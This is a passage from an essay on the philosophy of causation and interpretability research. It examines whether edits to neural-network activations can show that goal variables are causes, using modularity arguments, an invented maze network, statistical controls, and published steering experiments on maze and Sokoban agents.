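A causal claim can be true even if the effect disappears outside some range. A spring pulls back because someone has stretched it, even though the equation for its force would fail at twice the length. Woodward allows that true causal claims can differ in stability. If edits to G redirect the maze network only when a coloured square marks the target, the researcher should say that G is a cause of the network's behaviour in those mazes.

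Effects in the wrong direction are more damaging, because the argument for goals as causes requires behaviour to change in line with the edited goal. An edit that makes a model less sycophantic on a third of inputs and more sycophantic on the rest affects its answers, but an average that hides many reversals doesn't support the argument for every input. When the same supposed edit makes the model output "sweet" in one case and a bracket in another, the researcher has probably misidentified the variable. If so, the finding refutes the claim that this variable caused the behaviour, but leaves open whether another did.

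Steering may also fail because of the edit itself. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that this happens when a single straight direction cannot capture how a model represents a trait. In support, Braun finds that steering works better when the activations for answers with and without the trait are clearly separated along the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several model families.

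An edit can fail to change the goal, as the maze network's steering vector did in a run where h1 + h2 stayed below 1. Such a failure isn't evidence that the goal has no influence on behaviour. If the sum had risen above 1 and the network had still gone to B, that would have counted against G.

Researchers rarely have an independent rule for telling whether an edit to a language model has changed the variable. Without one, they could blame every failure on the edit, and no result would count against the claim that the model has the goal. So they need to set the rule before the test, using data from other runs.

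They also need to describe the range without referring to success, since "the edit works wherever it works" cannot be tested. They could say, for example, that the edit works in mazes with coloured squares, and then test it in a new maze. Fan and colleagues made some progress on this for steering by training a classifier to predict whether an edit would be too weak, successful or too strong from the model's activations during the first few words of its answer. On concepts it had not seen, the classifier scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The failures are therefore not random, and researchers may be able to predict where many of them will occur.

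## Whether a goal can be changed without changing the rest

An edit could send the maze network to B in every layout and still change more than its target. It might also shift where the network represents a wall, or make the network worse at getting round walls. A causal model is *modular* if one of its mechanisms can change while the others go on working as before. For the maze network, a simple model might have three equations:

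G = g(square)

W = w(maze)

M = m(G, W, positions of A and B)

Here W is the wall position that the network represents, M is the next move, and g, w and m are the network's rules. Setting the target to B replaces the first equation with G = B. If the model is modular, w still gives the correct wall position, and m still computes a sensible move from a target, a wall position and the positions of A and B.

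An algebraic example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with numbers filled in here, shows why this matters. Suppose that Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. Substitution gives Z = 7X, which fits every observation equally well. When X is 1, for example, both equations give Z = 7. But if someone sets Y to 0 while X stays at 1, the original equation gives Z = 1, and Z = 7X is false. Z = 7X held only while Y = 2X did, so it never described a separate mechanism.

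The maze network has a similar equation, "the move is towards A if the square is red and towards B if it is blue". In open mazes it holds on every normal run, but it can fail when an experimenter edits G.

### The case for modularity

Woodward (2002) argues in *What Is a Mechanism?* that each part of a mechanism must be changeable, at least in principle, without changing the others. If changing the rule for one supposed part always changes the rule for another, we have probably divided the mechanism up wrongly.

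One of Woodward's examples is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls it down, and friction resists with a force F = μN, where N is the force pressing the block and the slope together and μ depends on the two surfaces. Greasing the slope changes μ but doesn't change the rule for gravity. Moving the slope somewhere with weaker gravity reduces N and therefore friction, but F still equals μN. Modularity therefore requires the rule for one part to stay the same when we alter another, though the part's value may change.

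Biologists rely on the same assumption. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. On Jacob and Monod's model, a repressor protein normally blocks the genes for the enzymes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. The model predicts that mutants without a working repressor will make the enzymes all the time, and they do. The prediction assumes that losing the repressor doesn't alter how the enzyme genes work. If lactose switched those genes on directly, we wouldn't expect the mutants to make the enzymes when lactose is absent.

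Woodward is much less confident about psychology, where box-and-arrow diagrams rarely come with good evidence that anyone could change one box without changing the others. A diagram of a neural network with one box for its goal and another for its map of the maze needs the same kind of evidence.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, connect modularity to the causal Markov condition, which many methods of causal inference use. This condition holds that, given its direct causes, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. For example, once we know the atmospheric pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict a storm. Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating their effects is implicitly committed to this condition.

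### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks modularity is a convenient property that many causal systems lack. *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) describes a toaster in which heat expands a sensor until it completes a circuit, which releases a lever. The lever pushes the rack open and also breaks the circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but the rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing in the working toaster moves the rack alone.

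Cartwright argues here against the claim that every effect has some cause of its own, through which one could vary it separately. Pearl claims instead that one could replace a single law and keep the rest, and the three equations above use modularity in his sense. Cartwright mostly sets Pearl's version aside, but sees no grounds for assuming that the right replacement is always possible. She also objects that universal modularity seems to rule out a bomb that nobody can defuse, or a device sealed so tightly that reaching one part would disturb all the others.

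Hausman's defence is that the lever is only part of the complete cause of the rack's movement, which also depends on the bolts and on nothing blocking the rack. The circuit doesn't depend on all of these conditions. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes this the toaster it is, rather than causes operating inside it. Jamming the rack usually destroys its connection with the lever and doesn't provide a way to adjust the rack's position.

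The two sides may never agree on whether the bolts are causes. But someone could remove them and check that the lever still breaks the circuit, which is all Pearl's version requires in this case.

Their later exchange was mostly about the causal Markov condition. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument. They rebuilt it but did not answer all the criticisms of their views on manipulation. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) replied that their proof was invalid. One point of dispute was whether the condition fails for causes that produce their effects only with some probability. This point matters little for a network that always computes the same activations from the same input.

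Cartwright's more useful point for networks is that we can sometimes measure a cause's effect even if we can't change that cause alone. Suppose a pill raises patients' recovery scores by 5 points, of which 2 come from the experience of being treated and 3 from the drug. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving a control group a dummy pill, so they don't need a way to deliver the drug without a placebo effect. Similarly, an experimenter who can't change a network's target without also moving the represented wall could make a second edit that moves only the wall, then compare the effects of the two edits.

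So a goal can be a cause even if nobody can change it separately. But Cartwright's subtraction assumes a linear system, in which effects add up. In a neural network, the effect of changing the target may depend on where the wall is, so the experimenter has to test combinations of target and wall position.

### Units and goals

Single units always pass the test of modularity. An experimenter can replace the calculation of h1 with a constant, and every other unit will still apply the same function to its inputs. This works because software calculates each unit's activation as a separate step, and the same holds for a network with random weights. Unlike with Cartwright's sealed device, anyone who has a network's weights can intervene at any point in it.

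Goals are different because the same weights and units may serve many functions. Training rewards a network for making good moves and usually creates no pressure to represent its target separately from its map. If unit h2 helps determine both the target and the represented wall, then replacing the rule for G doesn't correspond to replacing the rule for any one unit.

A goal is modular if it can be set without changing the network's information about the world or its competence. W must still depend on the maze as before, and m must still produce a sensible route to whichever target is set. M2 and M4 concern whether a particular edit meets these requirements, whereas modularity requires only that some possible edit does, so one failed edit doesn't show that the goal isn't modular.

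### A two-by-two test

An experimenter can test for this by editing the target and the represented wall separately and then together. Suppose A is to the left of the start and B is to the right, behind a wall immediately next to the start. If the network represents the direct way to its target as blocked, it goes up to get round the wall.

Let h1 be 0.2 and h2 be 0.8, so G is A, and let a third unit, h3, be 0.4. In a *separable* network, W is "right" when h3 is at least 0.3 and "left" otherwise. In an *overlapping* network, W is "right" when h2 + h3 is at least 1 and "left" otherwise. The goal edit copies in 0.3 for h1 and 0.4 for h2, and the wall edit sets h3 to 0.1.

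| Edit | Separable network | Overlapping network |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, wall on right: left | A, wall on right: left |
| Goal only | B, wall on right: up | B, wall on left: right |
| Wall only | A, wall on left: up | A, wall on left: up |
| Both | B, wall on left: right | B, wall on left: right |

In the separable network, each edit alone makes it go up, and the two together make it go right. If each edit merely pushed the network upwards, that could explain the middle two rows but not the last. With both edits, the network walks into the real wall, as we should expect, because it now represents the wall as being on the other side.

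The overlapping network differs only in the second row. Lowering h2 changed the target to B, but it also reduced h2 + h3 to 0.8, which moved the wall in the network's representation. An experimenter who checked only whether the network set off towards B might count the intervention as a success.

The edit might also produce the same move by simply pushing the network right, or by making it ignore walls. To test this, the experimenter can keep the goal edit and raise h3 to 0.7, which puts the represented wall back on the right. If the network now goes up, the goal edit had moved the represented wall. If it still goes right, the edit disrupted something else.

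The fault was in the experimenter's first edit, because the overlapping network does allow a clean one. Lowering h1 to 0.1 and leaving h2 at 0.8 makes h1 + h2 equal 0.9, so G is B, while h2 + h3 stays at 1.2 and the wall stays on the right.

A more serious kind of entanglement occurs if the network has one unit for each combination of target and wall, with exactly one active at a time. The units are AR, AL, BR and BL, where AR means "target A, wall on the right". AR makes the network go left, BL makes it go right, and the other two make it go up. This network can be perfectly competent, and a probe can read its target by checking whether AR + AL is greater than BR + BL.

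But moving the activations along that direction doesn't produce the correct move for target B. If only AR is active at first, reversing the difference between the A units and the B units leaves AR at 0.5, AL at −0.5, and both B units at 0.5. "Left" and "right" then each score 0.5, while "up", the correct move, scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. To get the correct move, the experimenter has to turn off AR and turn on BR. If the wall were on the left, the experimenter would have to turn off AL and turn on BL instead. So the experimenter must know where the wall is before changing the target.

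The target still makes a difference to this network's moves, because swapping AR for BR changes the move from left to up. But the network has no mechanism for the target that is separate from its mechanism for the wall. Modularity can also be partial. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, treats being machine-like as a matter of degree and accepts that many biological systems differ from what we expect of machines. For example, a trained network's mechanism for its target might be separate from its mechanism for walls but not from its mechanism for speed.

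### Evidence from trained networks

Jing Huang and others published RAVEL, an early benchmark for this problem, in 2024. It tests whether an edit can change one attribute of something a language model knows about, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The best method on Llama 2 extended distributed alignment search by training directions to change the intended attribute and leave the others unchanged. These attributes are not goals, but a search for a goal direction could use the same two requirements.

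Some steering results also show entanglement. Opiełka and colleagues made a "give the opposite" vector from French prompts, and it changed the language along with the task. When Yang and colleagues steered in languages other than English, the answers were less fluent, which looks more like a loss of competence.

Developers can also design a network to represent goals separately. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict which of 24 places simulated pedestrians were going to. The places fell into six categories, such as food and classes. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. The network has one channel of 24 numbers for the pedestrian's desires and another of 24 for beliefs about which places are open. The final stage receives only these two channels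 and a summary of the path so far. During training, the simulator supplied the correct desires and beliefs, and the network learned to match them.

When the network had seen half the path, replacing the desire channel with one that favoured a single new category raised that category's predicted probability by an average of 34 percentage points. Belief edits marked the pedestrian's real destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. They lowered the destination's probability by only 1.5 points for pedestrians from the training set and 2.4 points for new ones. When Doering and colleagues averaged the results for each pedestrian, this effect was clear only for new pedestrians.

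The edit to desires leaves the belief channel unchanged, but the wiring guarantees this because neither channel feeds into the other. The experiment does show that a separable variable may have little influence, since removing the belief channel changed the accuracy of the predictions by less than one percentage point.

A labelled channel may also come to match its label less well during training. The belief channel's score for identifying places the pedestrian wrongly believed were closed peaked at 40 per cent early in training and fell to 33 per cent by the final version. Doering and colleagues think the network lost some accuracy about beliefs because this improved its predictions of destinations.

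Separation did not make the predictions worse, however. With combinations of false beliefs absent from training, the network identified the destination 52 per cent of the time after seeing the whole path. A similar network with the same training signals but no forced separation did so 44 per cent of the time.

Doering and colleagues also gave the simulated pedestrian the edited state of mind and compared its new destination with the network's prediction. The network's top prediction matched in only 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the type of edit and the conditions, though its top five predictions did much better than chance. The network represents the pedestrian's desires to predict where the pedestrian will go, so the experiment doesn't show that a network's own goal would be separable, let alone one that nobody designed.

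### The objection from holism

Holists about the mind, such as Donald Davidson, hold that beliefs and desires make sense only as parts of a larger pattern. Someone who stops wanting to go to the beach will usually drop the plan to catch the bus, stop checking the weather forecast and perhaps never learn that it is going to rain. If changing one attitude rationally changes others, it may seem absurd to require that a goal be changeable while everything else stays the same.

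Modularity allows an edit to a goal to change whatever depends on that goal. Weaker gravity reduced the friction on Woodward's block without breaching modularity, because the rule linking friction to the normal force N still held. Likewise, setting the maze network's target to B should change its planned route, its estimate of the distance left and its next move, because these depend on the goal. It would be a bad sign if they stayed the same. An edit breaches modularity when it changes something that doesn't depend on the goal, or changes the rule by which something depends on it.

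To tell whether an edit affects the rest of the network directly or only by changing the goal, the experimenter can run the same maze with a blue square, so that the network heads for B without any edit. The edited run should match this unedited run in route, distance estimate and represented walls, and differ only in whatever records the colour of the square. If a represented wall moves in the edited run but not in the unedited one, the edit has probably disturbed it directly.

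The walls a network represents may also depend on its goal. A network that sees only part of the maze at a time will encounter different walls on the way to B than on the way to A. The causal model must then include an arrow from the goal to later values of W, and a change in W by itself is no longer evidence of entanglement.

One could use this reply to excuse any side effect by calling it an effect of the goal. Before making the edit, the experimenter therefore has to say which variables depend on the goal. The order of the layers also limits which side effects can be explained this way, because within a single step a goal in the fifth layer can't affect anything in the third.

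According to a stronger form of holism, a state is a goal only if it belongs to a suitable pattern of beliefs. On that view, erasing the network's whole map of the maze would also erase its goal, so the map and the goal would not be independently fixable. But the two-by-two test only replaces one wall in the map with another, and a network with a slightly different map can still have B as its target.

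## The conditions combined in one experiment

An experimenter can test all of these conditions on the maze network in a single experiment with seven steps:

1. Before editing anything, write down the goal variable, its possible values, the rule for reading its value from the activations, and the results that would count against the claim. The experimenter then can't redefine the goal to fit whatever the network does.
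2. Use one set of mazes to search for activations that might carry the variable. This keeps the search from influencing the test.
3. Edit those activations in new mazes. This rules out a candidate that works only in the mazes used to find it.
4. Rerun the new mazes with no edit, with a random edit of equal size, and with an edit towards the wrong target. These runs would expose a network that was going to the named target anyway, or that goes there after any disturbance.
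5. Set the target to the same value through several realisers. This rules out an effect that depends on one particular pattern of activations, which would violate conditional irrelevance.
6. Vary the walls, the starting point and the positions of the targets. This rules out an edit that controls a turn or a fixed place.
7. Check that the network still has correct information about the maze and can still get round walls. Like the two-by-two test, this rules out an edit that changes the destination by disturbing something else.

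One published experiment comes close to this design, but its variable is an object's velocity, not a goal. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained networks with 192 hidden activations to predict the movements of two colliding objects. They edited the activations once, as if one object had a different velocity, and let the network predict the next twelve steps by itself. They set the criteria for passing in advance, worked out the details of the edit on three networks, then tested the fixed procedure on three newly trained ones. The edit passed in two of the three, and random edits of the same size passed in none.

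They also tried to change an object's position. The predictions passed the basic accuracy test in all three networks, for small, medium and large shifts. But the predictions also passed with no edit and with a random edit. Without those comparisons, the position edit would have looked like a complete success. A maze experiment could mislead in the same way if the network usually passed through B on its way to A.

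### Choosing the control edits

A random edit is a weaker control than it seems, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a randomly chosen direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction the network uses. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that their random directions all lay in a narrow range close to perpendicular. If an edit outperforms a random one, its direction matters, but that direction may not represent what the experimenter thinks it does.

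The effect of one random edit may also be a poor predictor of the effects of others. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured outcome by about 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions instead of one.

A stricter control is to repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. In the maze experiment, the researchers would randomly relabel which runs were heading for A and which for B, then construct an edit from these labels as before. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this control to study whether a hint that had changed language models' answers also influenced their later explanations. In the model with the largest effect, editing along the direction for the hint had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with a similar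 spread to the activations. But a direction made from shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of it had little to do with which hint the model had seen.

Shuffling can also make a control too similar to the real edit. Luo and colleagues built directions from the original examples with randomly chosen signs. They measured how similar each was to the original direction using the cosine, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. About a quarter had a cosine above 0.5, and every one that matched the original's average effect had a cosine above 0.8. A shuffled control with a strong effect may therefore contain much of the real direction. It makes sense to use both kinds of control and report how closely each resembles the real edit.

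The experimenter should also measure how far each edit moves the activations. Eftekharizadeh points out that two directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes, because replacing an activation vector's component along a direction changes the vector more for some directions than for others.

### An invented example with 200 mazes

Suppose researchers have found a candidate goal variable in a much larger maze network. They draw 200 new mazes with varied layouts. The unedited network goes to A in all of them, and the researchers try to send it to B. The numbers here are invented.

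| Edit or check | Result | Mazes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | reaches B | 0 | 0% |
| Random edit of equal size | reaches B | 10 | 5% |
| Edit towards A | reaches B | 4 | 2% |
| Edit towards B, first realiser | reaches B | 164 | 82% |
| Edit towards B, second realiser | reaches B | 158 | 79% |
| Edit towards B, third realiser | reaches B | 96 | 48% |
| Map check after the first realiser | information survives | 190 | 95% |

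The 95 per cent interval for the first realiser is about 77 to 87 per cent. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between this result and the 5 per cent for random edits. The researchers can conclude that editing the activations to this pattern causes the network to go to B in most mazes of this kind. A shuffled-label control would strengthen the case that the edit works by changing the target.

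For the map check, the researchers can adapt a method from *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024). They train a probe to predict the positions of the walls from the activations, and check that its predictions are the same before and after the edit. The probe needs its own training data, in which the target and the walls vary independently. Otherwise its predictions might depend partly on the target, and a change in the target alone could look like damage to the map. Canby and colleagues also use a probe to check whether an edit fully changed the intended property. In their tests on the language model BERT, every method traded off changing that property completely against leaving others alone.

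Even if every maze that failed the map check was one where the network reached B, the edit would still have succeeded with the map intact in 154 mazes, or 77 per cent. The researchers also need to check whether the network still takes sensible routes round walls.

A language model has many more abilities to check. Raj allowed steering edits to lower scores on three general tests by no more than a set amount. When the limit was 1 percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the chosen edits both worked and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7 per cent did. Some edits that passed still damaged abilities the three tests didn't cover.

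### Why the third realiser matters

Across the three realisers, the edit works in 418 of 600 runs, or 70 per cent. This average is a misleading measure of control over the target, because two realisers work well and the third fails about half the time. The third does influence the network, since using it sends the network to B far more often than a random edit does. But the researchers can't say that setting the target to B sends the network there regardless of how the target is set.

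Examining the 104 mazes in which the third realiser failed should help to explain the failures. If the network went competently to A, the rule for reading the target may be wrong, and the third pattern may not set the target to B. If the network got stuck, the edit probably damaged its map or its ability to use the map. If nearly all the failures came in mazes with long detours, the third realiser may work only over short distances. Any of these explanations would be a new hypothesis that the researchers would need to test on new mazes.

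### What the percentages estimate

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026) provides statistical methods for experiments like this one. The first step is to define the quantity being estimated. Score a run 1 if the network reaches the named target and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity is then

θ = the average of Y(x, i), with x drawn from D and i drawn from Π,

where Y is the score, x is a maze, i is an edit, D is the population of mazes and Π is the range of edits, with a probability for each. The 82 per cent in the example estimates θ when Π contains only the first realiser. The 70 per cent estimates it when all three realisers are equally likely.

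The choice of edits can greatly affect the measured accuracy of a simplified network. The paper tests a simplified version of a digit-recognising network that keeps half the units in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each of these units had a 10 per cent chance of having its value swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Each figure measures accuracy under a different rate of swapping, so neither can be reported as the simplified network's accuracy in general.

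The margin of 5 points in the maze example assumes that the researchers decided on 200 mazes in advance. If they check the results every 20 mazes and stop when they like them, they have many chances to stop on a lucky streak, and an ordinary 95 per cent interval misses the true rate more than 5 per cent of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate at every sample size at once. This guarantee holds even if the researchers check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

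This protection makes the intervals wider. With the sample size n fixed in advance, the paper's simplest formula gives a margin of

√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. For 200 mazes and a δ of 0.05, this is about 10 points. It is wider than the usual 5 because the formula assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1. To allow for repeated checking, the paper replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which increases the margin to about 19 points.

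With that margin, the true rate for the first realiser could be as low as 63 per cent, and the rate for random edits could be as high as 24 per cent, so the main result stands. But the rate for the third realiser could be as high as 67 per cent, which overlaps the first realiser's interval. Researchers who had kept checking the results therefore couldn't use these intervals to show that the third realiser was worse, though they could have shown it if they had fixed the number of mazes in advance.

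The paper also describes intervals that narrow when the scores vary little. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 2,000 runs, these intervals reduced the margin from about 7 points to about half a point. The gain would be smaller for the third realiser, because yes-or-no results vary most when the success rate is near 50 per cent.

Searching through many candidates creates a similar problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights to see whether the analysis finds an explanation there too.

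If the maze researchers tested 50 candidates on the same 200 mazes and reported the best, the simplest correction would be to divide δ by 50, which would raise the fixed-sample margin from about 10 points to about 14. They don't need this correction if they test only one candidate from the search on the new mazes. But if that candidate fails and they try another on the same mazes, those mazes have become part of the search.

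Researchers may also want to concentrate on edits that seem likely to fail. The paper allows this if they reweight the results. For example, if they test the third realiser three times as often as Π specifies, each of those runs should count a third as much. In the paper's experiments, concentrating on these edits made it slower to confirm a high success rate.

These methods measure how often an edit works, but the paper acknowledges that they can't show whether the proposed variable captures the network's causal structure. Lin and Liu (2026) make the same point in *Position*: "Validation is not identification." They want researchers who copy activations between runs to state their assumptions, which may include that the edit covers every route by which the variable acts and doesn't activate a dormant one. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions.

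### How to read a failure

The strongest evidence against the causal claim is an edit that changes the target, according to the rule fixed in advance, but doesn't change where the network goes. If this happens across many natural realisers and layouts, the variable as defined is not a cause of the destination in those mazes. If an edit always sends the network to the left-hand edge, wherever B is, that refutes only the label "heading for B". Some failures only narrow the claim, for example to mazes with coloured squares, to small mazes or to some of the realisers.

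A failure leaves the question undecided if the edit didn't change the target, if it also damaged the map, or if there were too few mazes to tell. The question also remains undecided if a control edit works as well as the real one. Eftekharizadeh argues that such a result shows only that the experiment has "not established" the causal relation, since another edit might establish it.

Even a well-chosen edit can fail for reasons that leave the question open. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied language models that put a minus sign where a plus belonged in a calculation. They fixed their predictions before looking at the test data and reported all 6 failures among their 29 checks. In Llama 3.3 70B, removing one direction from the activations corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration problems. The same kind of edit changed almost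 nothing in Phi-4, although that model also determines the sign in its last layers. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to about 15 layers all writing the sign.

Backup pathways can also hide a cause. Removing three name-choosing components from GPT-2 Small lowered its preference for the right name by only 0.28 from 2.57, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes to compensation by eight other components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes the idea that backups switch on. It argues that such components oppose the main ones all along, and that removing the main ones merely releases the opposition.

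A preliminary test makes a failed edit easier to interpret. Before testing their small edit, Liu and Chen checked that replacing the network's entire hidden state produced the right prediction. The maze researchers could similarly run each maze again with a blue square, so that the network heads for B, and copy a whole layer from that run into the original one. If this doesn't send the network to B, the failure of a smaller edit in that layer is only weak evidence against the candidate. If copying the whole layer works but the smaller edit doesn't, the candidate is at most part of what carries the target.

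## What experiments on goal-like variables have found

Researchers have changed what several trained networks do by editing activations that seem to concern a goal. Most of these edits changed either the network's planned route or its representation of where the target was, and few tried to change which target it pursued. Each experiment covers only part of the seven-step design.

### The location of a target and the choice of target

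In the simple model of the maze network, the next move depends on the target G, the represented walls and the represented positions of A and B. Suppose A is on the left, B is on the right, and the network is heading for A. An experimenter can make it turn right by setting G to B or by making it represent A as being on the right. The second method leaves G unchanged, just as telling someone who wants coffee that the kitchen is upstairs will send them upstairs without changing what they want.

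The experimenter can distinguish the two edits by moving B.

| Edit | A on the left, B on the right | A on the left, B at the top |
|---|---|---|
| None | left, to A | left, to A |
| Represent A as being on the right | right, to where B is | right, to an empty square |
| Set the target to B | right, to B | up, to B |
| Plan a longer route to A that starts to the right | right, then round to A | right, then round to A |

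The last row shows an edit to the network's plan, which changes its moves but not its destination.

Editing a network's representation of its target's location can still give good evidence about its goals. If the network goes wherever it represents A as being, in many layouts, then its later layers are working out routes to A, which is a good reason to say that it pursues A. But these edits leave G set to A, and interventionists can test whether G is a cause only by changing it. A network trained with only one target may have no activations that could be set to "B", in which case its pursuit of A would lie in its weights.

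### Redirecting a network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a 3.5-million-parameter network, one of the cheese-seeking maze networks from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralisation. When the cheese is not in the top right corner, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

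Mini and colleagues first looked at 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model using only three distances, such as the number of steps from that square to the cheese, predicted the result correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. This shows that the layout affects where the network goes, but not that the network has an internal variable for its choice.

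About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked 11 channels by eye because they had high values where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze and recorded the network's preferred move at the square where the routes separate. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

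The second figure tests conditional irrelevance, because the copied activations are a different realiser of the same cheese location. If the channels carried only that location, the move should never have changed. The first figure is harder to interpret, because it counts every change of move, including those that don't lead towards the copied location, and because many copied locations would have required the same move anyway.

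A comparison with 11 randomly chosen channels in 30 mazes supports the same conclusion. The table shows the average change in the network's move probabilities.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place in the other maze | Cheese anywhere in the other maze |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese channels. Even for them, more than two thirds of the change also occurred when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of location is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried no other information.

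They also edited the location directly by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a point in one channel, to 5.5. This often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels.

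These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates for whole paths. If the network made the right move with probability 0.695 at each step of a ten-step path, it would have a 2.6 per cent chance of completing the path without an error. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location.

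All of these edits in effect change the network's information about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues also made two steering vectors that might seem to change the goal itself. The first, the "cheese vector", is the difference between the activations with the cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to head for the cheese in 100 mazes, probably because it removed the network's information about the cheese rather than its goal. In most of the mazes they inspected, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas an edit that removed the goal should work wherever the cheese is.

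The other vector is a better candidate for a change of goal. To compute it, Mini and colleagues altered each maze so that the network could get further into the top right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority the corner has, and that the vector raises this priority.

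However, the vector was made by opening up a path, so adding it may make the network represent a path that isn't there. The edit would then change the represented layout and violate M2 as an intervention on the goal. Subtracting the vector did not make the network less likely to go to the corner, which is some evidence against the idea that the vector controls a priority. One could test this idea in mazes where the path to the corner is already open. An edit that only adds a path should do little there, while an edit that raises the corner's priority should still draw the network away from the cheese.

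### Editing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained on the game represents a plan that affects its behaviour and predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead.

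*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested such plans by changing them. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. The researchers trained some probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square, and others to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. "Never" was also a possible answer for both. Each probe provides a vector in activation space for each answer, and adding that vector to a square's activations should make the network represent the answer there.

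The experiment used 25 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The unedited network always took the short route. The edit added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones of similar size.

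| Layer edited | Player's path, trained probes | Player's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is one of the better experiments on modularity because the network had to solve the level, so an edit that wrecked its abilities would count as a failure. After an edit to a few squares, the network also filled in the rest of a connected route by itself. One control edit isn't enough, because the random probes' results varied so widely. For the player's path, the standard deviation of their success rates was between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked far better than others.

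The "never" part of the edit leaves some doubt about what the edit changes. A network would also take the long path if it represented a wall across the short one. The edits were less successful without the "never" part, especially for the player's path. The edit may therefore act partly on what the network represents as possible, and only partly on its choice between possible routes.

Results on another set of 200 levels partly resolve this doubt. In these levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor that the player needs later. The unedited network failed all of them, although it solved most when forced to wait a few steps before moving. Adding a direction at one or two squares, without adding "never" anywhere, let it solve many of these levels without the wait. This worked only in some layers. In the second layer, for example, editing the player's path was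 highly successful, but editing the box's route did no better than a random edit.

The experiment provides strong evidence that the plan causes the moves, but it doesn't vary the plan's goal. The network is still pushing boxes onto targets whichever route it takes.

### Why a high success rate can be a bad sign

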